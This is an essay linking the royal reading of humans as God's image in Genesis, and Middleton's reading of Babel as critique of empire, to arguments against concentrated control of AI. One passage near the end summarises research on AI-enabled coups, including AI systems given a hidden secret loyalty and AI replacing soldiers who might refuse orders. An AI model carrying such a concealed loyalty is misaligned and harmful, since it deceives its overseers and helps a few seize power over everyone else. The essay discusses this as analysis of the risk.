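# The royal image of God in Genesis and the control of AI by a few

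## Kings as images of gods, and what it means for a few to control AI

In the first chapter of the Bible, human beings are made in the image of God (in Latin, *imago Dei*). Jewish and Christian thinkers have disagreed for some two thousand years about what this means. Many biblical scholars now connect the phrase with kings. In the ancient Near East, the region from Egypt to Mesopotamia (roughly today's Iraq), scribes and courtiers called certain kings the image of a god. On this view, the author of Genesis took that title and gave it to everybody. The objection from Genesis is that if every human being holds royal rank before God, a few companies or rulers may not use artificial intelligence (AI) to rule the rest. This argument depends on what an ancient writer would have meant by an image, and on what the few would hold if they controlled AI.

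### The passages

On the sixth day of creation in Genesis, after making the land animals, God proposes to make humankind "in our image, according to our likeness", and to let them rule over the fish, the birds, the livestock and everything that moves on the earth. God then creates them, male and female, blesses them, and tells them to have children, fill the earth, subdue it and rule its animals (Genesis 1:26-28). Older writers usually call this commission to rule "dominion". God gives it to both sexes, without mentioning a king or a nation, and does not list people among the creatures to be ruled.

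The phrase is rare for so famous an idea. Middleton (1994) points out in *The Liberating Image?* that the Hebrew Bible (the Jewish scriptures, which Christians call the Old Testament) applies it to humankind in only two other passages, both early in Genesis. Genesis 5:1 introduces Adam's family tree with a reminder that God made humankind in his likeness. The word "image" is missing there, but two verses later Adam fathers a son, Seth, in his own likeness and image. In Genesis 9:6, after the flood, God forbids shedding human blood because he made humans in his image. By then humans have disobeyed God and filled the earth with violence, so the author evidently thought they had kept the image, whatever it is.

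Readers usually consider Psalm 8 alongside these passages. Its poet marvels that God has crowned humans, put everything under their feet, and made them little less than *elohim*, a word that can mean God or the lesser heavenly beings. The psalm does not use the word "image", but it does give humans a crown and rule over animals.

Most scholars assign the three Genesis passages to the Priestly writer, their name for the author or school behind one layer of the first five books of the Bible. They often date this layer to the Babylonian exile or soon after. Early in the sixth century BC, Babylonian armies took Jerusalem, burned its temple and deported much of Judah's upper class to Babylonia. The exile lasted until the Persians conquered Babylon in 539 BC and let the deportees go home.

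The date of Genesis 1 matters because it determines which kings its author could have had in mind. Middleton, an Old Testament scholar who has done much to develop the link between the image of God and kings, prefers the sixth century for two reasons. Biblical writers often commented on older texts, but hardly any commented on this one. And a prophet of the exile asks what image anyone could compare God to (Isaiah 40:18), which would be an odd question from someone who knew Genesis 1. Both are arguments from silence, and Middleton acknowledges that the dating of these books is unsettled. Still, Crouch (2010), in *Genesis 1:26–7 as a Statement of Humanity's Divine Parentage*, reports that the attribution of Genesis 1 to a priestly writer has survived challenges to the wider theory of how the books were put together, and that most scholars still date that writer to the exile or just after it.

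### Statues, gods and a king

The Hebrew word for "image" in Genesis 1 is *tselem*. Bible Hub's lexicon entry *6754. tselem* lists cast-metal idols and painted pictures of men among its uses, and in two psalms it means something like a mere semblance. Its cognate in Akkadian, the language of Babylonia and Assyria, is *ṣalmu*, which mostly means a statue.

For a long time scholars tried to soften this. They reasoned that a priestly author who detested idols would hardly have called human beings statues, so perhaps he added the second word, "likeness", to make the first less physical. Then archaeologists found a ninth-century BC statue at Tell Fekheriye in Syria, inscribed in Akkadian and in Aramaic, a close relative of Hebrew. The Aramaic text uses cognates of both Genesis words to refer to the statue itself. Crouch thinks the find has essentially ended attempts to prove that "likeness" was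 the less physical term. Søes, in *Image of God (Imago Dei)*, an article for the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, still thinks "likeness" is evidence against the statue reading, because no other Old Testament writer uses the word for a cult image. The inscription does not quite answer this objection, since it shows how the word could be used in Aramaic, and Søes's argument is about Hebrew usage.

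Babylonians believed that a god was present in its statue once priests had performed the right ritual. Instructions for that ritual survive on a clay tablet from Babylon, written in the same century as the exile. According to the translation in ETANA's *Mouth-Washing Ritual for a Cult Statue*, the priest first washes the statue's mouth in the craftsmen's workshop. He then takes the god by the hand and leads him to the river, where he puts an axe, a chisel and a saw inside the thigh of a ram and throws it into the water. The god spends the night in an orchard. On the second day the priest binds the craftsmen's hands with a scarf and pretends to cut them off with a wooden knife, while each man swears that he did not make the statue and that the smiths' god did. The priest opens the god's eye, walks him through the street to his temple and seats him in the inner room.

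The ritual with the wooden knife shows how seriously people took this. Everyone present knew who had carved the statue, but the ritual cut the carver's tie to it. From then on the statue counted as born in heaven, and worshippers could treat it as the god in person, dressing it and offering it meals. An image in this sense is the place where a god who lives elsewhere is present and acts.

Kings could also be called images of gods. Crouch cites a letter whose writer tells Esarhaddon, king of Assyria in the seventh century BC, that he is the very image (*ṣalmu*) of Bel, as his father was. Bel, "the lord", was a title of Marduk, the chief god of Babylon. Egyptian scribes more often described their pharaohs this way. Such language is part of what scholars call royal ideology, the beliefs by which these states presented the king as the gods' chosen representative on earth.

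Assyrian kings also had statues. *The Trials of Esarhaddon*, a study of a conspiracy against the same king, notes that royal statues stood next to the image of the god in every major sanctuary of Assyria, and at city gates. The German scholar Gerhard von Rad took such statues as the model for Genesis. In his reading, God sets up humankind as a sign of his rule, as a king sets up his likeness. Middleton's *Image of God*, a later encyclopedia entry, treats this comparison as secondary to the older pairing of the god's statue and the living king, each a visible body through which a god was thought to rule.

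### Three readings of the image

For most of Christian history, theologians knew nothing of this, because scholars did not decipher Akkadian until the nineteenth century. They asked how humans resemble God and differ from animals, and mostly concluded that the image is the rational soul. Augustine, for example, found a copy of the Trinity in the mind's memory, understanding and will.

The Swiss theologian Karl Barth gave the relational reading its best-known form in the twentieth century. In this reading, being God's image means being made for relationship. God can address human beings and they can answer, and they exist from the start in relation to one another, as "male and female".

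According to the royal reading, the image is an office. God appoints human beings to represent him by ruling the earth, as a king was supposed to represent his god by ruling a country. The evidence comes partly from the statues and kings, and partly from the chapter itself, where God creates by decree like a monarch and speaks of the image immediately before the commission to rule.

In 1994 Middleton described the royal reading as a "virtual consensus" among Old Testament scholars, and Søes agrees that for at least two generations the field has leaned towards explaining the image from Near Eastern parallels. Some scholars dissent. Søes argues that ruling is a consequence of the image, not its content. Much depends on a single Hebrew preposition, which can mean that God made humans "as" his image or "according to" it, and grammar alone cannot settle which. Crouch reasons from Seth, who is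 in the image of his father Adam, that calling humans God's image means calling them God's children. She still grants that giving everyone a royal title is probably part of the message. The most radical proposal is in van Wolde's *Towards a New Understanding of the Image of God in Genesis 1:26–27* (2026). She examines every use of the verb usually translated as "create" and concludes that it means "separate", so that God set humankind apart as his image. She calls this a minority view.

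These disputes matter less to the objection from Genesis than one might expect. Verse 28 gives the commission to rule to everyone made in God's image, whether the image consists in ruling or ruling only follows from it. Someone who believes the image is the rational soul can accept that much. The royal reading adds a contrast with kings, the idea that the author was taking something away from them.

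Scholars often call this move "democratization". Crouch traces the claim to the biblical scholar David Clines, Middleton writes of the "democratization of power" in an encyclopedia entry, and the word has reached popular writing such as the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Insight 6*. The term is loose, because nobody in Genesis 1 votes, consents or holds anyone to account, and God confers the rank. Democracy also shares out power over fellow citizens, whereas the subjects in Genesis 1 are animals. A closer comparison would be a country that knighted all its inhabitants. Its constitution and government would stay the same, but nobody could any longer claim a special place on the ground of being a knight. Most of the argument is over how much follows from a change of that kind.

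### What the few would hold

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group gains or keeps power over many people by controlling advanced AI. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. They call a case "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: the group's power comes from AI, the group uses that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

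That is a high bar, and an objection based on people's rank might apply well below it. Stead and Hobbs hold that such power does harm only when its holder uses it against others. Someone who believes that all humans are royal may disagree, because even a kind king's subjects rank below him.

"Control of AI by a few" covers at least three different things, and an argument against one of them may leave the others alone.

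One is market power. A company that sells something others cannot do without can set the price and the terms. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the computing capacity for AI. These are large shares of one industry, but that is still some way from power over everyone. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, notes that no company yet earns as much as 1% of GDP.

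Another form of power is setting the values and rules of systems that other people depend on. Whoever builds an AI system decides what it will refuse to do, what it treats as true or important, and whose instructions it follows when two people disagree. These decisions would matter far more if the system assessed benefit claims, taught children and advised ministers than they do while it drafts emails. In the extreme case 80,000 Hours describes, such systems run the economy, the government and the army, and the goals their makers gave them become the main force shaping the future. A company could hold this power without charging high prices, and a government could hold it without owning a data centre, by telling companies which values and rules to build in.

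The last is the use of AI to take over a state or to make an existing hold on it permanent. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always needed generals, officials and security chiefs, any of whom might turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could make such people unnecessary.

In practice these three kinds of power would overlap. 80,000 Hours expects wealth to buy political influence, and political power to bring in wealth and control over what people hear. But some of them are closer than others to what a king of Assyria claimed. Esarhaddon ruled people, and his correspondent's flattery placed him between them and a god. He would have recognized the ambition of a president who used AI to stay in office for life. A chip maker with most of the market claims no authority over its customers. Those who write the rules for a machine that millions consult fall somewhere in between, with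 no formal authority over its users but perhaps much of a king's influence. If every human being has the rank that such kings kept for themselves, is that an objection to any of the three?

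## The case that Genesis gave everyone the king's rank in order to deny kings their claim

An argument from shared rank would be stronger if the writer of Genesis 1 meant to take something away from kings, rather than just borrow a grand word for humanity. Middleton has made the fullest case for this, in his 1994 essay and his book *The Liberating Image* (2005). Earlier scholars had noticed that Genesis gives everyone a royal title. Middleton also looked at why Babylonians thought ordinary people existed, and concluded that the writer of Genesis 1 was responding to beliefs about both kings and ordinary people.

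### Why the gods made people

The Babylonians' grandest account of creation is *Enuma Elish*, a poem of about 1,100 lines that priests came to perform every year at the New Year festival. In their edition, also titled *Enuma Elish*, Haubold, Helle and colleagues (2025) date the poem to around the end of the second millennium BC. Its hero is Marduk, the god of Babylon. Tiamat, the primordial sea, has raised an army of monsters, and the other gods cannot stop her. Marduk agrees to fight her if they make him king. He kills her and builds the sky and the earth from her body.

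On the sixth of the poem's seven tablets, Marduk announces that he will make a creature called Human, who will take over the gods' toil so that they can rest. He needs blood to do this, so he asks the gods to name who started the war, and they name Qingu, Tiamat's general. They tie him up and slit his veins, and the god Ea makes humankind from his blood. The gods, now free, spend a year making bricks and then build Babylon's great temple in thanks. Later they give Marduk fifty names, one of them because he created humankind to spare the gods he had defeated.

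*Atrahasis*, a Babylonian poem from the seventeenth century BC, has a fuller version of the same idea. In Livius' *The Epic of Atraḥasis*, the lesser gods dig out the Tigris and the Euphrates and complain for at least forty years. One night they burn their tools and surround the house of Enlil, the god in charge. The great gods admit that the work is too heavy. They have the birth goddess mix clay with the flesh and blood of a slaughtered god to make a human being who will "bear the yoke". She then tells them that she has put their drudgery on man. Wilcke, in *Atramḫasīs, OB version from Sippir, Tablet I, lines i.1-iii.16*, translates the gods' work as corvée, the unpaid labour that a state demands of its subjects.

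Middleton's 1994 essay mixes up the two poems slightly. He has the defeated gods in *Enuma Elish* complain of overwork before Marduk acts, whereas Haubold and colleagues explain that Marduk foresees the trouble and makes humans before anyone rebels. This doesn't affect his argument, since people exist for the same purpose in both poems. In the book he adds three more texts, two in Sumerian and one in Sumerian and Akkadian. RJS (2014), a blogger summarizing the book chapter by chapter, reports in *Humans Created to Serve the gods?* that Middleton finds one theology in all five texts, in which humans exist to house and feed the gods by building temples, bringing sacrifices and maintaining the canals and fields that supported both.

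Middleton thinks the god's blood in humans counts against them, though one might take it as a sign of distinguished ancestry. He thinks so above all of *Enuma Elish*, where the blood comes from an executed rebel and humans therefore descend from the losing side.

### From serving gods to serving the king

Neither poem mentions a human king when it describes the making of humankind. Middleton adds the king by drawing on what else scholars know about Mesopotamia. He describes its society as a steep hierarchy, with the gods at the top, then the king, then priests and courtiers, then officials, soldiers and merchants, and peasants and slaves at the bottom. Royal ideology explained the king's position by describing him as a god's adopted son and image, while the creation stories explained the position of the peasants. Middleton writes that together they mean "the gods are served precisely by serving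 the king".

In 1994 he knew of nobody else who had combined the two beliefs in this way to explain Genesis. The combination is his own inference, but it has solid historical support. In the earliest Sumerian cities, as RJS reports from the book, the temple, the palace and the free citizens existed side by side. Over time the palace took control of the temples and their land. By the reign of Hammurabi, in the eighteenth century BC, free citizens owed work on the canals under the king's supervision. A man carrying mud there was therefore doing for the king the work the gods had made him to do.

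The stories may also have helped kings justify wars abroad. In *Enuma Elish*, Marduk creates the world by winning a war, and a king who was the image of a god could present his own wars as the same defeat of chaos. Middleton thinks this is how the myth's violence came to justify Assyrian and Babylonian conquest.

### What the author of Genesis 1 changed

Against this background, some small details of Genesis 1 seem deliberate. God makes humans last, but he does not need them to do anything for him. He gives them plants to eat (Genesis 1:29), whereas the Babylonian gods expected people to provide their food. In *Atrahasis*, the gods find the growing human population unbearably noisy, send a flood to wipe it out, and afterwards use infant mortality to keep numbers down, but God in Genesis tells people to multiply. He also gives the title of image to everyone, so the creatures the Babylonians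 had described as labourers hold the office the Babylonians had reserved for the king.

Middleton also sees a threat to priests here. Babylonians met their gods through statues and kings, and whoever controlled the statues controlled access to the god. If every human being is an image of God, nobody needs to go through a palace or a temple to reach him. RJS (2014), in *Genesis 1-10 as Ideological Critique*, reports that Middleton connects this in his book with the later Protestant teaching that all believers are priests.

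Without the words "male and female", a reader could have taken "humankind" to mean only men, or only heads of households. The Zurich Old Testament scholar Konrad Schmid (2024) observes in *Wie der Mensch zum Ebenbild Gottes wurde* ("How the human being became God's image") that a reader in the ancient Near East would have expected the man alone, but the biblical author names both sexes and does not rank them. Middleton, who was replying partly to feminist theologians' distrust of all talk of rule, takes the phrase as proof that ruling is not a male trait. He concedes in a note that neither Israel's main theology nor its customs treated women as men's equals, and he claims only that the verse held the seed of something better.

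The contrast between labourers and rulers is easy to exaggerate, because people in Genesis work too. In the next chapter, God puts the first man in a garden to till it. In *Created in God's Image*, a restatement for general readers, Middleton (2025) takes "rule" to mean keeping animals and "subdue" to mean farming. A Judean peasant and a Babylonian one would have spent the day in much the same way. The difference was whether the peasant worked as a servant by nature or as someone to whom God had entrusted the land.

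In a passage Perriman quotes in *Notes on J. Richard Middleton’s The Liberating Image*, Middleton writes that humanity's status towards the nonhuman creation is like a king's status towards his subjects. He needs a further argument to apply this to politics, and he offers two. The first is that a king can no longer claim authority as the only image of a god, though he may still claim it as a conqueror or a protector. The second, as McKeown reports in a review of the book, is that the God of Genesis is a generous creator who shares power with his creatures, and that people should govern in the same way. If the image is supposed to act like the original, a ruler who hoards power is a poor image of God. The second argument applies to more rulers, but it depends on a portrait of God drawn from the whole creation story. Perriman, who rejects the royal reading, instead sees a workman who labours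 for six days, is pleased with the result and rests on the seventh.

Middleton points to other jabs at Babylon in the chapter as evidence that its author was answering Babylon. The sun and the moon, both gods in Babylon, are called only "the greater light" and "the lesser light", the stars are mentioned as an afterthought, and no battle precedes creation. Haubold and colleagues, who specialize in Babylonian literature, also give him some support. They count Jewish authors in exile among those who wrote counternarratives to *Enuma Elish*, along with at least one Babylonian poet and Assyrian propagandists after Assyria sacked Babylon in 689 BC. Since people evidently did write answers to this poem, Middleton's general picture is plausible, but this does not show that the verse about the image was part of such an answer.

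### Why the exile matters

If the author wrote in the sixth century BC, his first readers lived under the system that Middleton describes. They had lost their king, their temple and their land, and each year Babylon celebrated Marduk's kingship. According to the city's creation story, they existed to work. Middleton thinks Genesis 1 gave such people a sense of their own dignity. He links it to God's promise at Mount Sinai that Israel would be "a kingdom of priests" (Exodus 19:6), a promise the exiles had reason to doubt.

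He thinks Babylon's culture was a danger as well as its force. It was the most admired of its day, with the best buildings and the oldest literature, and a deportee might come to see himself as the Babylonians saw him. RJS notes that Middleton, who grew up in Jamaica and moved to Canada, compares its influence to that of the United States on its neighbours.

The date is a problem for one of his later claims. In the 2025 piece he writes that the idea of universal royal status "helps explain" why Israel, unusually, lived for centuries without a king before it acquired a monarchy. A chapter written during the exile cannot have had that effect, because the monarchy had already ended, so the idea would have to be much older than the text. His 1994 version avoids this problem. In it he says that Genesis 1 contained no radically new view of human beings, and that its author gave an existing suspicion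 of kings a bold symbol.

The Bible has plenty of evidence for that suspicion. Gideon, a war leader, refuses a crown, saying that God rules Israel (Judges 8:22-23). The prophet Samuel objects when the people ask for a king (1 Samuel 8). The law in Deuteronomy 17 allows a king but limits his horses, wives and gold. In the Mesopotamian king lists, by contrast, kingship comes down from heaven, and Middleton stresses that in Israel's own account it came late and at the people's request. He goes slightly too far when he calls the early chapters of Genesis a world without monarchy, since Genesis 10:10 gives the hunter Nimrod a kingdom. But that kingdom begins at Babel and God has no part in founding it, so the exception fits Middleton's argument quite well.

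### The Tower of Babel as a story about empire

Genesis 1 shows people ruling animals, so a story about people ruling people would help anyone using it to argue against human rulers. Middleton finds one in Genesis 11. Everyone on earth speaks one language. People settle on a plain in Babylonia, bake bricks, and start building a city and a tower with its top in the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God comes down to look, confuses their language and scatters them. The city's name, Babel, is the ordinary Hebrew word for Babylon.

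Middleton thinks the Babel story is about empire, though most people who know it take it as a lesson about pride. His best evidence is the single language. Genesis 10 has already listed the nations, each with its own tongue, so a world with one language is odd at this point unless someone imposed it. Assyrian kings boasted of doing so. RJS's *Babel as Ideological Critique* describes an inscription in which Sargon II, who reigned from 722 to 705 BC, says he made conquered peoples with strange tongues accept a single voice. On this reading, God helps the builders' subjects by breaking up the empire and sending its peoples out across the world, as he had wanted when he told humankind to fill the earth.

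*The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel* (Middleton 2012), a conference paper that Middleton described as unfinished, also compares Babel with Egypt. The builders of Babel say "Come, let us" build, "lest" we be scattered. In Exodus 1:10 Pharaoh says "Come, let us" deal shrewdly with the Israelites, "lest" they multiply and leave. He then makes them build store cities with brick and mortar. In both stories, people with a building project fear losing the population.

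Middleton also changed his mind about the tower of Babel. In the book he had taken it for a fortress, because the Hebrew word often means one and because he saw nothing religious in the story. The biblical scholar John Walton persuaded him that it was a ziggurat, the stepped tower beside a Babylonian temple. Walton argued that ziggurats were meant for gods to come down, not for people to storm heaven. Building one was therefore a way of claiming that heaven approved of the city. The new reading helps Middleton's case because it brings the Babel story closer to *Enuma Elish*. In that poem the gods bake the bricks and build Babylon's temple themselves, whereas in Genesis people bake the bricks and God comes down and stops the work.

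The weak point of this reading is that nobody in the Babel story does anything obviously wrong, and the story has no king, slaves or violence. The biblical scholar Theodore Hiebert concludes that there was no sin to punish and that the story explains how the world came to have many peoples and languages. The Christian Century reports that another scholar, Richard Elliott Friedman, does not see a critique of empire in it either, while Ronald Hendel is unconvinced by Hiebert. Middleton grants that the text names no sin and that the builders' pride is not the issue. He suggests that the author left the violence out on purpose, so that the story would look as peaceful as Babylon's image of itself and readers would have to find what was missing. This is ingenious, but the same argument could explain almost any missing evidence. Middleton admits that the text requires no single interpretation and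 that a reader's own place in the world affects whether the story sounds ironic. Even RJS, a sympathetic reader, thinks he sometimes stretches a point to make everything fit.

Other scholars share Middleton's view that the Babel story is about an empire. Arie van der Kooij read it against Assyrian sources in *The City of Babel and Assyrian Imperialism*, an opening lecture to a congress in Leiden. Samuel Boyd's book *Babel* also treats the story as a critique of Assyria. But according to the summary by its publisher, Fortress Press, the book argues that the earliest version had nothing to do with many languages. That would leave Middleton's conclusion in place but remove his best evidence for it.

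Scholars usually assign the Babel story to a different writer from Genesis 1, so it cannot tell us much about what the Priestly writer meant by the image of God. Middleton reads the chapters as parts of one finished book, which is fair for a Jew or a Christian who treats that book as scripture. Such a reader finds in Babel a God who objects when people gather too much power in one place, which Genesis 1 does not offer. Whether he objects on behalf of the people subject to that power depends on the violence that Middleton has to read into the story.

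### Attacking kings, or only sharing their title

Scholars who agree that Genesis gives everyone a royal title may still disagree about whether its author was attacking anyone. Middleton takes the strongest view. In 2025 he called the idea a radical critique of royal ideology and a form of resistance to it. Edward Curtis made a nearly as strong claim about Egypt in a passage quoted in the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Insight*. He imagined the Israelites' delight in affirming that Pharaoh, for all his magnificence, was not the one who deserved to be called the image of God.

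The same article quotes a more cautious view from Nahum Sarna's commentary on Genesis (1989). Sarna held that the wording of Genesis 1:26 comes from the vocabulary of kings and has become democratized in the Bible, so that "each person bears the stamp of royalty". This claim is about where the phrase came from and whom it now covers, so it could be true even if the writer of the verse had nothing against kings.

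Jonathan Sacks, Britain's chief rabbi from 1991 to 2013, brought the idea to a much wider audience. In his commentaries on the weekly Torah reading, he explained that people in the ancient world had regarded emperors and pharaohs as images of God, and that Genesis made everyone royalty, with equal dignity under God's sovereignty. He also read Babel as a protest against empires that force one culture on everybody.

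Jon Levenson, a Jewish biblical scholar at Harvard, argues in *Creation and the Persistence of Evil* (1988) that the whole human race stands to God as a Near Eastern king stood to his god, chosen, protected and appointed to rule on his behalf. But his book is mainly about God's mastery over chaos, and it treats human beings as deputies with no authority of their own. Middleton notes that Levenson cites a royal reading of the image by Saadya, a tenth-century rabbi, and that another appears in a 1605 catechism by the Socinians, a Protestant group who rejected the Trinity. These readers had no access to the Akkadian texts about kings as images. They thought God had made people to rule, but did not see this as denying the claims of Babylonian kings. The contrast with kings is a modern addition to an older interpretation, so it needs its own evidence.

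Middleton argues that the writer of Genesis took the title from the king of Babylon, but Schmid argues that it was vacant because Judah no longer had a king of its own, which left the attributes of kingship free to pass to everyone. He adds that the vacancy makes the sequence of events understandable but does not yet explain it, and that something before the fall of Jerusalem must have prepared the way. Schmid (2022), in *Wie der Mensch zu Gottes Ebenbild wurde*, identifies three such developments. The writer of Deuteronomy had taken the absolute loyalty that Assyria demanded from conquered peoples in its treaties and redirected it to God. The prophets had measured kings by ordinary human standards, and the fall of Jerusalem seemed to prove them right. The laws on slavery had also been bringing the status of slaves closer to that of free people.

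His 2024 article sets this in a longer history. In early Egypt, Schmid writes, only the king was thought to have a "heart", the part of a person that plans and decides, and everyone else had to listen to his. Egyptians and Mesopotamians gradually came to believe that all people could direct themselves, but they still left responsibility for the world with the king. Genesis 1 gave that responsibility to everyone. Schmid sees the chapter as an early conceptual precondition of egalitarian thinking, but he says that the Bible is neither a democratic document nor a work of democratic theory, and that it is a long way from Genesis 1 to the American Declaration of Independence. Crouch, in *Made in the Image of God*, suggests another origin for the royal features. They may be left over from an older Israelite tradition about God commissioning the king, in which case they were more inherited than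 intended as a provocation.

Someone who wants to criticise rulers today could still use Schmid's version. It requires only that people can reason from the text to equality, whatever its author felt about Babylon. But much of the political force then comes from the later reasoning, and people who reject that reasoning do not contradict anything the author plainly said.

Joshua Berman's *Created Equal* (2008) relies mainly on other parts of the Bible, especially the covenant at Sinai, though Berman, like Middleton, also contrasts Israel with the Mesopotamian belief that people exist to serve the gods. The Hittite emperors, who ruled from what is now Turkey, made treaties with lesser kings, who owed them loyalty and in return kept their crowns and a certain honour. Berman argues that God's covenant with Israel has the same form, except that the lesser party is a whole people, so the ordinary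 Israelite holds the position of the lesser king. He then traces this idea through the laws on kings, land and debt, which restrict what powerful Israelites may do to poor ones. Unlike Genesis 1, those laws deal directly with power over other people, but they were for one nation and allowed its members to own slaves.

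## The case against AI in few hands that starts from shared royal rank

Walter Kim, president of the US National Association of Evangelicals, presented the royal reading in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, he wrote that people in the ancient Near East had used the image of God to justify the power of kings. He argued that Genesis "democratizes royal dignity" by extending it to everyone, "slave and sovereign".

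He concludes that every person has inestimable worth and that technology exists to raise it. He wants believers to help shape public policy because the market alone will not protect children, truth or human dignity, and he thinks regulation can prevent harm without holding back progress. These demands concern how AI treats people, so one company could meet all of them and still control most of the world's AI.

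### Who has linked Genesis to the control of AI

Kim had been in Rome in October 2025, when Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement on the ethics of AI. According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, they started from the belief that God formed all people in his image and likeness, which gives them dignity, rights and a responsibility to look after the world. They asked for AI that is accurate, transparent and secure, respects privacy, and serves human dignity and the common good. They also complained that authoritative AI systems were "subordinating human judgment and agency". They opposed building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks, until people agree that it is safe, controllable and "desired by the broader public". This last condition comes closest to shared rule because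 it would give the public a say in whether anyone builds such a system, though not in who would own it.

The coalition met again in Athens in May 2026. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, participants reaffirmed the statement and launched Moral Compass, a project to train religious communities and develop ways to measure how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values.

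Kim does oppose concentrated power. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, lists him as an endorser of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration rejects AI monopolies, calls for democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life, and warns against any development that would irreversibly limit humanity's options. Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Ralph Nader also endorsed it, and a text for all of them could hardly depend on one interpretation of Genesis. So Kim believes both that everyone has royal rank and that AI should not concentrate power, but it would be unfair to credit him with deriving the second belief from the first.

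Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, spoke more directly about power at the Rome meeting. Gong (2025), in *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that information, capital and technology, "and thereby power", were becoming concentrated in unprecedented ways. Jones (2025), in *God, Humanity and AI*, quotes a sharper remark Gong had made that summer, that power in the hands of a few is a challenge to the common good, especially when some of them "think they know best for all society". Gong mentions the image of God only in closing, but he does bring up Babel, and recalls a rabbinic tradition that the builders wept more over a broken brick than over a dead brickmaker. The rabbis supplied violence that is missing from the biblical story, and Middleton's reading needs that violence for God to be acting on behalf of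 the builders' subjects.

Other writers make similar criticisms using different arguments. Uriah Kim (2026), president of the Graduate Theological Union in California, describes the present as a time of "digital empire" in *What does AI reveal about creation and vocation?*, an article for the Christian Century. He writes that powerful institutions build AI systems that extract knowledge much as older empires extracted labour and natural resources. His language would suit Middleton's account of Babylon. He made much the same case three months earlier, without using the image of God, in Religion News Service's *To adopt AI or resist it?* (2026). There he recommends education that trains people's judgment, and he does not ask anyone to give up control. In Good Faith Media's *No Rainbow*, a biblical scholar discusses the flood and the few places on the ark, and observes that those who bear the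 burdens of progress rarely define its terms.

Miles DeBenedictis, a pastor who also builds AI products, takes this further step most clearly in *Tools, Not Taskmasters*. He points out that the commission to rule does not cover other people, and he calls it a corruption of the commission when some image-bearers subjugate others. He proposes asking of any use of AI whether it helps people rule creation or hands rule over people to a system or whoever controls it. A pastor's use of AI to research a sermon passes this test, while a government's use of it to score citizens' behaviour fails. A hospital could pass when it uses AI to speed up diagnosis but fail when it uses AI to rank patients by their predicted social value.

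DeBenedictis does not mention that ancient kings claimed to be images of gods. He takes his villain from Isaiah 14, where the speaker boasts that he will climb above the stars and be like the Most High, and he follows the old Christian tradition that this speaker is Lucifer. The chapter itself introduces the poem as a taunt against the king of Babylon, but DeBenedictis does not use the king in his argument.

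Jonathan Barlow accepts that the image is partly a calling to rule, and he also welcomes powerful AI. His essay for the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, describes AI as a divine gift for the work of filling and subduing the earth. In his view people will always use technology to rule other people, and what matters is whether they do it justly. He also thinks God objected only to the Babel builders' refusal to spread out, not to the city's size or its new building methods. So the objection from Genesis needs both the royal reading and an argument that control of AI by a few would take away something God gave to everyone.

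### How control of AI becomes power over people

The religious writers mostly assume that whoever controls AI will have power over everyone else. Researchers who study the risks of AI have tried to explain how.

The market for AI models is about as concentrated as the markets for chips and computing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, which let one company's software send requests to another's model. The figure leaves out people who use chatbots at home. The paper cites it to argue that a fault at one of these companies could cause failures at many others at once, but a company that can do this by accident could presumably also do it on purpose.

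*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason why rivals might not catch up with a dominant company. Suppose two companies follow the same path of growth and one is a year ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader always produces twice as much as the other. But if output doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows tenfold in the third, the leader produces twice as much, then four times as much, then ten times as much, without having to cheat. It is uncertain whether growth would accelerate for long enough, but if it did, a small head start would matter far more than it does in ordinary industries.

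People may also come to depend on AI for things they cannot do without. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a society in which people cannot take part without dealing with AI systems that a handful of corporations control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that when AI selects what citizens see before public institutions have noticed a new story, the state's authority comes to depend on the power to inform.

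All of this would make some people very influential. Stead and Hobbs also raise a more serious possibility, that these people would no longer need anyone's help. The Bible illustrates how needing help can limit a ruler. King Saul suspects the priests of Nob of helping his rival David and orders his guards to kill them. The guards refuse to harm priests. Saul then turns to Doeg, a foreigner in his service, who kills eighty-five of them (1 Samuel 22:17-18). A king whose servants may refuse an order has to find someone willing to carry it out, and he may not always be able to.

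Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how AI could remove this difficulty. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that leader alone. Someone inside an AI company could give the systems a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while governments and armies came to rely on them. Or a few senior people could keep for themselves the AI that is best at designing weapons, planning and hacking. They name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as most likely to attempt such a coup, and they think it could happen even in an established democracy.

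*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that requires no plot. States and markets have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, a government has less reason to care what its citizens think. Citizens may lose their influence even if each decision to use AI is sensible. Kulveit and colleagues think all of humanity could lose control this way, including the people who own the AI. Their scenario therefore fits awkwardly with an objection to rule by a few, although people who don't own the AI would probably lose their influence first.

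### Keeping the title and losing the office

The owners of AI might be generous and pay everyone else a comfortable income, and many people would gladly give up work on those terms. The objection from Genesis is strongest in this case because it explains why the income would not be enough.

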